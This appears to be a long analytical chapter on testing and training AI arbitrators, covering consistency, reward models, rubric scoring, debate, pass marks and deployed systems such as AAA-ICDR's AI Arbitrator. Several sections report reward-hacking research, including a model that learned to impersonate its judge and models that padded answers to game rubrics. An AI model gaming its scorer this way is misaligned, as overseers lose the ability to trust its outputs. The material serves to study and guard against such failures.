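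In Epstein's wargame, most of the apparent difference between models under the Free method was noise. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports the opposite for six models that applied written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. It measures agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Each model's agreement with itself over three runs was between 0.74 and 0.97. Agreement between models from different companies averaged only 0.55 with rules in Korean and 0.71 with rules in English. When the models wrote a reason before the verdict, agreement between them rose to 0.64 and 0.78. An institution would have to measure on its own files how often a model disagrees with itself and how often models disagree with each other, since the balance between the two evidently varies with the task.

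The models in the Korean study also differed in how literally they read the rules. When a customer only hinted at facts that would trigger an exception, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model. An owner who could choose the model might well prefer a literal one for disputes about written change orders.

Rizner suggests that parties name a "model of record" in their contract. This would stop either side from choosing the model after the dispute arises, but it wouldn't help a consumer who had no say in the contract. The model may also become unavailable before the contract ends. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to use its successor for the later ones. It would be safer for the institution to choose the model, record its exact version with each award, and repeat its tests before changing it.

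A panel of models can average out their individual leanings but not the ones they share. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, while each model agreed with the court's result on only 46% to 54%. The models may have picked up similar leanings in training, or the summaries may have pushed all of them toward the same answers.

### Systems that are consistent and wrong

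Epstein's Rigid method always gives the same ruling for the same inputs because it is a formula. But the formula starts from the player's own stated odds, so a player who exaggerates gets an easier target. Repeating the calculation would not reveal this. Epstein does not claim that any of the four methods gave better rulings, since the exercise had no correct answers to compare them with.

An arbitration system could have the same problem. A program might find for the contractor if the file contains a signed change order and for the owner if it doesn't. It would give the same result on every run and whichever party's submission came first, ignore the contractor's name, and be unmoved by a clever advocate. It would also respond correctly when a tester added a signed order. A developer who rewarded only consistency might be satisfied with it, even though it would wrongly reject claims without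 a signed order when a statute overrides the clause requiring one or the owner has given up the right to rely on that clause. Testers could expose the error by adding such a statute to the file, but knowing that the statute matters takes the same legal expertise as writing an answer key.

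## Turning the criteria into a training signal

The tests in the previous sections score existing systems. A developer can also use scores to train a system, by giving it a *training signal*, which is a label, score or reward that makes some outputs more likely than others. An institution could train an adjudicator on its past awards, on experts' choices between drafts, on a rubric, or on invented disputes whose facts it knows.

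### Imitating past awards

The simplest method, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a language model to reproduce the award in an old case from the case file. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of each word in the real award. This method needs only archived files and awards, but the model learns to copy careless awards as faithfully as careful ones. Training also gives the word that names the winner no more weight than any other word in a ten-page award.

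In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own decisions, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A developer can therefore reward only the parts of a decision that matter. *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, has separate rewards for statutory articles, charges and the sentence. The reward for articles is the share of the model's articles that the court also applied, multiplied by the share of the court's articles that the model found. If the court applied two articles and the model lists those two and two others, it gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Listing every article in the code would therefore earn very little. The model is still trained to match the court's decisions, including any bias in them.

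### Learning from experts' choices

Experts can usually choose between two drafts faster than they can write one. A developer can collect many such choices and use them to fit a *reward model*, which gives each draft a number, R. Under the usual formula, the probability that an expert prefers draft A to draft B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

A draft that scores one point more than another should win 73% of the time. The adjudicator then writes new drafts and the reward model scores them, so no expert has to read them. This saves money, but the reward model may be badly wrong about drafts unlike the ones the experts compared.

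*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with two kinds of reward for training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on Chinese legal tasks. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the other came from reward models. Legal experts helped write the criteria for the reward models, but the preferences came from automated scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts' own choices would work.

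| Training | Legal elements, out of 100 | Chain of reasoning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitation | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then reward for correct answers | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Imitation, then reward model | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The "legal elements" score averages five tasks, such as naming the right statute and the length of a criminal sentence. Training with the reward model raised this score by six points over imitation, but raised the reasoning score by only 0.4 points. Rewarding correct answers left both scores nearly unchanged. It also lowered the score for the statutory basis of the reasoning to 37.9, from 42.1 before any training.

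Style improved much more. Cai and colleagues trained a model to write text that resembles real judgments in features such as vocabulary and sentence length, and its score on a separate test of legal style rose from 3.1 to 8.5 out of 10. The scales aren't comparable, but an institution should be prepared for the style of drafts to resemble that of real awards well before the reasoning does.

### Scoring drafts with a rubric

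With a rubric, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a draft meets. If a change-order rubric has criteria worth eight points in total and a draft earns six, the reward is 0.75. An LLM usually decides whether the draft meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a question with a checkable answer as a rubric with one criterion. Developers can also combine rubric rewards with checkable ones. *LegalEvolver* (2026) rewards a system for its outcome and format, and adds a rubric reward for how it searches legal databases. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards beat either alone.

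Many of these experiments train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes attempts with positive values more likely.

The marks from the Polish exam show how much the choice of scorer matters. Suppose the three drafts had been one model's attempts at one case. The committee's totals of 37, 30 and 8 would give the drafts by GPT-4.1, Claude and Bielik values of +0.97, +0.40 and −1.38. GPT-4o's totals of 88, 90 and 85 would give them +0.16, +1.14 and −1.30. Training on GPT-4o's marks would mostly promote Claude's draft, which cited articles that do not exist. Because GPT-4o gave all three drafts the same mark for legal provisions, that criterion would not have affected which draft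 training favoured.

Questions that are much too hard have the same effect, because every attempt fails. *Autodata* (2026) uses AI to write legal questions and rubrics for training a small model. It instructs its checking model to lean towards sending back questions on which the small model scores near zero every time.

### Inventing disputes with known facts

An institution could also train the adjudicator on invented disputes. It might decide that the site manager said "go ahead" but set a limit of $20,000, and then have a language model write the emails, site diary and witness statements, with one witness lying. The adjudicator would earn a reward for finding out what happened. The institution could produce thousands of these disputes, and the labels would not contain past arbitrators' mistakes.

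*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) used material of this kind to test human judges, though not to train a model. It used short detective stories in which the evidence allows competing interpretations but the author has named the culprit.

The system may learn the habits of whoever wrote the disputes. For example, if the lying witness always gives the longer statement, a system can earn full rewards by disbelieving the longer statement. Before trusting the results, the institution should test the system on real disputes in which decisive evidence turned up later.

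Inventing the facts also doesn't settle the value judgments. An author can stipulate what the manager said, but if she stipulates that the contractor relied on it *reasonably*, she has only added her own opinion to the labels.

### When experts split 60 to 40

Suppose ten arbitrators read the oral-approval file, and six find for the owner. The developer trains a model to imitate all ten decisions. If the model gives the owner a probability p of winning, the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the arbitrators' decisions is

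0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p).

Training increases this quantity, which peaks at p = 0.6. At that point the model has learned exactly how arbitrators vote on such a file, but it must still choose a winner to make an award.

An AI arbitrator could pick the winner at random with these probabilities, but two identical claims would then end differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), which conflicts with the aim of treating like cases alike. If it always followed the majority instead, identical claims would get identical results, but the minority view would never win. Out of 100 contractors with identical $60,000 claims, about 40 would have won before randomly assigned human arbitrators. Under the majority rule, none would win, and owners would keep about $2.4 million that would otherwise have gone to contractors.

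Paying every contractor 40% of his claim, or $24,000, would be consistent and leave the total unchanged. But if the only question is whether the contract entitles him to the $60,000, no arbitrator in the example thinks $24,000 is the right answer.

Reinforcement learning can make this choice without anyone noticing. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen arbitrator and 0 otherwise. If 60% of arbitrators find for the owner and the model does so with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when p = 1. The model therefore learns always to find for the owner, even though an imitating model trained on the same labels learned to output 60%. A split of 51 to 49 would eventually have the same effect.

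Even with better labels, developers still have to make a choice. If arbitrators mark every result they could defend, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, a developer can give full reward to either result in a contested case. Training then stops pushing the system towards one side, but the system keeps any leaning it already had.

A model that predicts judges well therefore still needs a decision rule, which the institution has to write. The institution could set a default with listed exceptions, as in the Semi-Rigid method, so that both parties know the rule in advance. It could instead refer contested claims to human arbitrators, which gives the minority view a chance but makes the result depend on who hears the claim. The model's probability is a poor way to select claims for referral, since a 0.6 can come from the model misunderstanding a settled case as well as from disagreement among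 judges.

Whichever rule the institution chooses, it should be careful about training later versions on awards the system drafted. If the system always follows the majority view, the archive will soon show agreement on a question that still divides arbitrators.

### Raising the score without improving the awards

*RubricArmor* (2026) summarises research on *reward hacking*, in which a system raises an imperfect reward while getting worse at what the reward was supposed to measure. With a learned reward model, quality can start to fall partway through training even though the reward keeps rising.

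Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and no access to the correct answers during training. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete. The model learned to game the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, which is a bad sign for preference-based rewards.

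Human arbitrators would notice a draft that impersonated them, but length or citations may sway them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a deliberately bad reward for legal answers that counts citations (weighted 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), and ignores whether the answer is correct. No institution would choose this reward, but a reward model could end up close to it if the experts tended to prefer drafts with more citations.

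Models can game rubrics in a different way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One LLM scored the model's answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies scored them only for evaluation. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

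With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. One common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. A scorer could make the same mistake with the criterion "explains whether the manager had authority and whether the contractor could rely on it", so an institution should split such criteria in two.

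A stronger scorer didn't fix the rubric. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The judges were AI models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, but a legal rubric could easily have the same imbalance. A rubric that lists ten topics an award should discuss will favour an award that discusses all ten, even if it invents testimony about two of them.

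Penalizing errors is an obvious remedy. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts the items in a legal rubric into core requirements, optional extras, errors that lose credit, and conditions that determine whether another item applies. Under a scheme like this, a change-order draft could lose most of its reward for inventing testimony, no matter how many topics it covered.

A reward for consistency is the easiest to game, because a system can earn all of it by ignoring the arguments and always finding for the owner. As in the consistency tests, the developer should include pairs of files that differ in a decisive fact. If these made up half the pairs, always finding for the owner would earn only half the available reward.

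A scoring model can share the errors of the system it scores. *Engineering AI Judge Systems* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that strong models are biased towards outputs from their own model family. If both models treat a 14-day notice period as 28 days, the scoring model will reward the mistake every time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for such problems by having a stronger model from another family score the same answers and measuring the gap between the two scores. This helps, but models from different companies can still make the same mistake.

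A developer can also test how quickly a system would exploit a flaw in its scorer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a scoring model and look for when the system starts to exploit them. An institution could make a copy of its scorer that favours long awards, train the system briefly against it, and check whether its monitoring catches the change.

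### Keeping one test out of training

Once a system has been trained to raise a score, a high score may mean that its awards are good or that it has learned to fool the scorer. Developers should therefore leave at least one criterion out of training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker scorer, the panel's score peaked before training ended, while the training score finished at or near its highest. On a separate medical test, the model's performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, yet a developer who looked only at the training score would have had no reason to stop.

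Testing on held-out case files isn't enough if the same reward model scores them, because it will make the same mistakes on the new files. The test has to use a different kind of scoring from the training signal. A blind comparison by human arbitrators is a good candidate, especially with planted errors, and it is too slow and expensive to use as a reward anyway.

Developers can also spoil a test by using it to choose between versions, as may have happened with the search system Karp and colleagues chose for the Polish exam. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a model's score on following instructions from 0.756 to 0.795 while making its answers a third shorter, which suggests that rubrics don't always encourage padding. But the researchers measured this gain on the same questions they used to pick the best version, so some of it may be luck. If a developer tests 20 versions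 on 100 settled cases and every version is really 90% accurate, the best will score about 95% by chance. The institution should keep a final set of cases that nobody uses until the developer has chosen a version.

### Debate before a weaker judge

As AI systems get better at writing awards, the people and models that score those awards may miss more mistakes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The method assumes it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one.

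The parties to an arbitration already argue before the adjudicator. Debate would add an argument about the draft award, in which one system defends the draft, another attacks it, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward.

Kenton and colleagues tested this design on their mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This would matter for contested disputes, where nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

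Without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. It also learned to nitpick, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of them, to see when a critic is useful. In three of five pairings, a critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing,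 so an institution could begin with a single critique.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

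Rhetoric can also influence human judges. Liu and colleagues had language models argue over who committed the crime in their detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or repeat an early claim. Among 369 participants, the changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, but training a debater to win would also select for rhetoric that sways the judge.

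### Whether debate works for contested cases

The tasks in all these experiments had correct answers. Many statements in an award are also either right or wrong, even in a contested case. A critic can point out that the draft cites a clause that isn't in the contract or relies on something the manager never said, and the judge can check the file. The results on code and mathematics give some reason to expect debate to help with errors like these.

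It is much less clear that debate can help decide whether the contractor's reliance was reasonable. Competent arbitrators could defend either answer, so neither debater has to lie, and the supposed advantage of arguing for the truth disappears. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. When the models read a description of the judge before choosing a side, they tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured earlier. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

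In training, a reward from such a debate would mostly reflect the judge's preferences. If the weaker judge gave six of its eight votes to drafts that favour written terms, those drafts would earn 0.75 and the others 0.25, and the system would learn to favour written terms every time. This is the majority rule from the 60-to-40 example, except that the majority is repeated votes by one weak model. An institution could avoid this by rewarding the critic only for errors that the judge can verify in the file, and using its written decision rule to choose between defensible results.

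## Setting the pass mark and checking decisions in use

Training can improve an adjudicator without making it good enough to use. An institution therefore needs a *pass mark*, which is the level of performance, relative to a stated comparator, that the system must reach before it is allowed to draft real awards. The institution should write the pass mark down before seeing any results, because a developer who already knows that the system makes clear errors in 6% of settled cases will easily find reasons to accept 7%.

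### Choosing the comparator

The American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides about its AI arbitrator, gives "human parity" as the benchmark, rather than "theoretical perfection". This is sensible because human arbitrators make mistakes too, but it leaves open which humans the system has to match.

One possible pass mark is the performance of the median arbitrator, the one in the middle if the institution ranked all its arbitrators by how often they get settled cases wrong. This standard is easy to explain and close to Volokh's average practitioner. But parties often choose their arbitrator, and those with a difficult claim may pick a specialist who is much better than the median. A system that only matched the median would serve them worse than that specialist.

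The arbitrator the parties would otherwise get is usually a better comparator, because that comparison measures the change they will experience. The institution has to recreate that arbitrator's working conditions in the test. If a small claim normally gets an afternoon of an arbitrator's time, arbitrators who have a week to decide it will set an unrealistically high standard.

Without a cheap AI arbitrator, some parties would get no decision at all. If a contractor claims $8,000 and arbitration would cost him $6,000, he will probably drop the claim, and the owner will keep the money whoever is right. Suppose 100 contractors drop such claims and 60 of the claims are valid, so 60 contractors wrongly go unpaid. An AI that decided all 100 claims and got 10% wrong would reduce the number of wrong results from 60 to ten, even if a human arbitrator would have got only five wrong.

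This is a good argument for offering the service, but a poor way to set a pass mark, because tossing a coin would also produce fewer than 60 wrong results. The comparison also leaves out who bears the errors. About four of the AI's ten errors would be orders against owners who owed nothing, which never happens when contractors drop their claims. A cheap service will also attract claims that human arbitrators would have heard, and the AI would make twice as many errors on those as the arbitrators would. Unless the institution can confine the system to claims that nobody would otherwise bring, it should use the human comparator for every claim.

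The institution should compare ordinary human awards with the AI's awards after an arbitrator has reviewed them, because the reviewed awards are what parties receive.

### Separate pass marks

An institution might set pass marks like these for change-order claims:

| What the institution tests | Pass mark | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear errors on settled cases | At most 2 percentage points more than human arbitrators | About 1,470 cases in each group |
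| Repeat runs | The winner changes in fewer than 5% of files | 200 files, with at most 4 changes |
| Decisive facts | The winner fails to change when it should in fewer than 5% of files | 200 pairs of files, with at most 4 failures |
| Reasons | Experts prefer the AI's award in at least 45% of blind comparisons | About 620 pairs of awards |

The system should have to pass every test, because an average score would let a developer make up for clear errors by improving the prose. But a good system can then fail through bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only 51% of the time. Allowing one retest on fresh cases would help, but it would also nearly double the chance that a bad system passes any single test.

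The limits for repeat runs and decisive facts are fixed numbers because a human comparison would be hard to arrange. An arbitrator who decides the same file twice is likely to remember her first answer. If the limit is four changes of winner in a test on 200 files, a system that changes the winner in 5% of files on average would pass only about 3% of the time, while one that changes it in 1% of files would pass about 95% of the time.

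For the written reasons, the 110 votes out of 200 in the earlier blind comparison would be enough to pass, since the lower end of the interval was 48%. A system only as good as the human arbitrators would usually get fewer than 110 votes from 200 pairs, and would need about 620 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. Whatever the vote, the institution should still read every award that the panel thought no competent arbitrator could sign.

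### How many settled cases a test needs

Suppose a system makes no clear errors in 150 settled cases. A system with a true error rate of 2% would do the same about 5% of the time (0.98^150), so the result is good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 2%, but not that it is close to zero. At 2%, an institution that issued 1,000 awards a year on settled claims would get about 20 of them plainly wrong. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after n cases without an error is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

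Comparing the system with humans takes many more cases, because the humans' error rate is uncertain too. Suppose human arbitrators err in 5% of settled cases, and the institution will accept a system that is less than 2 points worse. The number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470.

The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a system that is 2 points worse to 5%. The 0.842 gives a system that is exactly as good as the humans an 80% chance of passing. The product 0.05 × 0.95 measures how much the results vary by chance from one case to the next, and it is doubled because there are two groups. Dividing by the square of the margin means that small margins require many more cases. A margin of 5 points would need only about 235 cases in each group, but the borderline system would then err in 10% of cases, twice as often as the humans.

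An institution that sorted its cases by having ten arbitrators vote already has some of the human data. Arbitrators who changed their votes after reading their colleagues' reasons presumably made a mistake the first time, and counting every arbitrator's first vote gives ten human decisions per case. If arbitrators' mistakes are independent of one another, this reduces the number of cases needed to about 810, though that still means collecting 8,100 votes.

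Few institutions could manage this before launch. A more realistic plan is to start after 150 clean cases, with an arbitrator examining every draft closely, and to build up the larger comparison from live claims. The institution would relax the review only after the system had passed the larger test. This plan works only if the arbitrators actually examine the drafts closely.

### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

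AAA-ICDR trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). That is about as many as one group in the comparison above would need. The awards also reflect whatever faults the past arbitrators had.

Both parties must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. They upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the system summarises each item for them to check. It then writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of issues, which the parties can comment on. A human arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, settles which issues the system should analyse, and can give feedback on its analyses. Finally, the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if necessary and issues. The parties never see the analyses or the draft award, according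 to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

The parties are well placed to notice when a summary leaves out an email or misstates a date, and they can correct the error before the system decides anything. But they cannot object if the system misreads the change-order clause in its analysis, so only the arbitrator can catch that mistake before the award is final.

The system takes claims of up to $25,000, so the contractor's $60,000 claim would be too large. Even a smaller claim would probably be unsuitable if he and the site manager disagreed about their conversation, since Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that AAA-ICDR considers the system "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. AAA-ICDR plans to extend it first to disputes between health insurers and the providers who bill them, and later to disputes with more than two parties or across borders.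 Each extension would need its own test, because a low error rate on construction contracts is weak evidence of a low error rate on medical bills.

In March 2026, AAA-ICDR also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to give one party a private, non-binding decision based on that party's submissions. It covers both commercial and construction disputes (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Dechert suggests that parties use it to test their submissions before a real arbitration. This is sensible advice for clients, but it creates a problem for the adjudicator because a party could keep rewording its case until the simulator found in its favour. If AAA-ICDR tests the AI Arbitrator for persuadability, the tests should include submissions rehearsed this way against unrehearsed ones.

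AAA-ICDR reports that the system resolves disputes 20–25% faster and 35–45% more cheaply than ordinary documents-only arbitration. The speed figure doesn't fit well with its other claim, that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, because the midpoints of those ranges imply a time saving of 44%. The figures also could not have come from completed arbitrations when AAA-ICDR first gave them. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, four months after launch, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes the figures to "early testing".

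AAA-ICDR does not appear to have published any accuracy figure. Its slides describe accuracy as "defined, benchmarked, and monitored" and mention an evaluation against completed cases before launch. The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* adds that the organization monitors outcomes against those of experienced human arbitrators. These are the right kinds of check, but without results, outsiders cannot tell whether the system reached human parity. To assess that claim, they would need to know how many completed cases AAA-ICDR used, whether any were also in the training data, and how many disagreements were clear errors.

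### Arbitrus.ai

In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) make the bolder claim that their system, Arbitrus.ai, "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now" and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Gandall and McLaren are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which sells the system.

Arbitrus.ai decides a case before it looks for reasons. The parties file briefs, exchange evidence and answer written questions. Several classification models, which are programs trained to sort inputs into categories, then vote on whether the claimant wins, the respondent wins, the result is mixed or the case should be dismissed, with more weight given to the more accurate models. Language models then search for relevant cases and write an opinion to explain the result. Anyone who thinks an award should state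 the reasons that actually led to it, as Article 31(2) of the UNCITRAL Model Law suggests, has grounds to object to this design, however accurate the votes are.

To test the system, Gandall and colleagues had a language model write briefs for both sides of 100 short disputes. Human researchers then checked whether each opinion contained a *hallucination* (a fact, case or concept that does not exist), was *incomplete* (left the dispute unresolved) or was *ungrounded* (lacked a relevant legal authority). They found no hallucinations, no incomplete opinions and two ungrounded ones.

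None of these checks tests whether the right party won. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the best answer, rather than a sufficient one, would take much more research. The experiment also included no human arbitrators, so it cannot show that the system performs as well as they do. With only 100 opinions, finding no hallucinations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding two ungrounded opinions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

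The sample opinions show how much the checks could miss. In one, an insurer refused to cover Emily Carter because her application lacked proof of income. The opinion finds for the insurer because she did not meet the requirements. But it also says that she sent the new document three days after the insurer asked for it and never heard back, and it ends by suggesting that the refusal "may not be entirely justified". A reader can't tell why she lost. Another opinion finds for a landowner who had blocked a mining company's access, but its analysis concludes only that the landowner should win if the company broke environmental rules, without deciding whether it did. The researchers found none of the three faults in either opinion, but a panel of arbitrators would probably have refused to sign them.

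Respondents won 66 of the 100 disputes, including 10 of the 12 about insurance. Gandall and colleagues accept that this could indicate bias but think it more likely that respondents tended to have the stronger legal case. They also point out that most real insurance denials are upheld on appeal. That is weak support, because a language model invented these disputes and nothing ensured that they would reproduce real success rates. Having human arbitrators decide the same 100 files would have tested both the possible bias and the claim of equal performance.

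Gandall and colleagues argue that in practice a human reviewer would catch faults like the two ungrounded citations. But they plan to review only the first several arbitrations for each new client and then phase out the human checks. If 5% of drafts contained a clear error, a reviewer who caught every such error would still have a 60% chance of finding none in the first ten drafts.

They did publish their method and sample opinions, so outsiders can find these problems. AAA-ICDR makes a more cautious claim and keeps a human arbitrator in every case, but it seems to have published nothing comparable.

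### Checking decisions after launch

The AI's performance can fall after launch because the claims change, a vendor updates the model, or parties learn what sways it. The most informative check is to send a random sample of live claims to arbitrators who decide them without seeing the AI's draft. When an arbitrator and the AI disagree, senior arbitrators can judge whether one decision was clearly wrong or both were defensible.

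A small sample reliably catches only frequent errors. If 10% of the drafts contain a clear error, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 2%, the chance falls to 45%. The institution should also decide in advance what would make it suspend the system, such as three clear errors in 100 sampled drafts. Under that rule, it would suspend a system with a 5% error rate 88% of the time, and would wrongly suspend one with a 1% error rate about 8% of the time. AAA-ICDR's slides mention an ability to slow or pause expansion, but give no threshold for doing so.

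Institutions can also count how often the reviewing arbitrator changes the draft. This takes almost no effort, but the number is easy to misread. If arbitrators change the winner in 1% of drafts, it could be that 1% of the drafts are wrong and the arbitrators catch every mistake, or that 10% are wrong and the arbitrators, who are busy and find the drafts convincing, catch one mistake in ten.

Planted errors help separate these explanations. If arbitrators catch 20 of 40 planted errors, they are probably catching about half of the real ones, so a 1% rate of changes suggests about 2% of drafts are wrong. This assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. Before an arbitrator signs the award, the institution must also tell her about any planted error she missed.

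The random sample gives another measure of deference. Suppose arbitrators who have not seen the draft differ from it in 15% of claims, while those who have seen it change the result in only 1%. Seeing the draft apparently changes what many of them decide. That may be harmless in a contested case, where an arbitrator can properly accept a result she would not have chosen. But if the same gap appears in settled cases, arbitrators are letting clear errors through.

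In AAA-ICDR's process, the arbitrator can correct the system when it lists the issues and again when it analyses them, so a final draft that needs no changes may already include her corrections. An institution with a process like this should record changes at every stage and separate changes to the winner or the amount from changes to the wording.

Parties can find mistakes that arbitrators overlook, because they know the project and have money at stake. An institution could show both sides the draft award and give them a few days to point out factual errors. The losing side would be tempted to reargue the whole case, so the institution would have to limit comments to specific statements that the file contradicts. As in baseball, the share of challenges that succeed would not estimate the error rate across all decisions. If the losing party raises no errors, that is weaker evidence that the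 draft is accurate when the party had no lawyer.

### Why few set-aside awards prove little

A vendor's claim that no court has ever set aside one of its system's awards is little evidence that the awards were correct, because courts mostly don't look for mistakes. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) lists the only grounds on which a Quebec court can annul an award, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a party's inability to present its case, or a failure to follow the agreed procedure. A judge may not ask whether the award was correct or even reasonable, so an award can be "surprising, or even legally tenuous" and still stand.

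US courts are similarly restricted. Horton told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 otherwise required. Claims within the AI Arbitrator's $25,000 limit would usually face the same obstacle in federal court.

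The Quebec case is the exception, and Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. A care provider in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority. Their agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the provider's association gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. His award cited legal writings and court decisions that do not exist.

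The provider and its association asked the court to annul the award. They argued first that Quebec law forbids contracts to change the legal time limit for bringing a claim, which was three years here. The court rejected this ground in April 2026 because any mistake the arbitrator had made about the law would concern the merits. They also argued that he had handed part of his decision to an AI tool, although the parties had chosen him to make it. The court accepted this on the balance of probabilities, inferring it from the false citations.

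According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a summary of the decision, the citations were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's legal analysis, apart from those the parties had given him. The court thought that checking the citations might have led him to reconsider. It told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator, but declined to rule that every use of AI, or every false citation, would justify annulment.

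The court never decided whether the claim was too late, so the new arbitrator could dismiss it again. If the AI tool had cited real cases and misread them, the award would probably have survived. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect over-reliance on AI when there are no hallucinations. Detecting it from the award alone will become harder as models invent fewer cases. An arbitration institution has better evidence than a court because it can compare the draft with the signed award and see how the same arbitrator handled planted errors.

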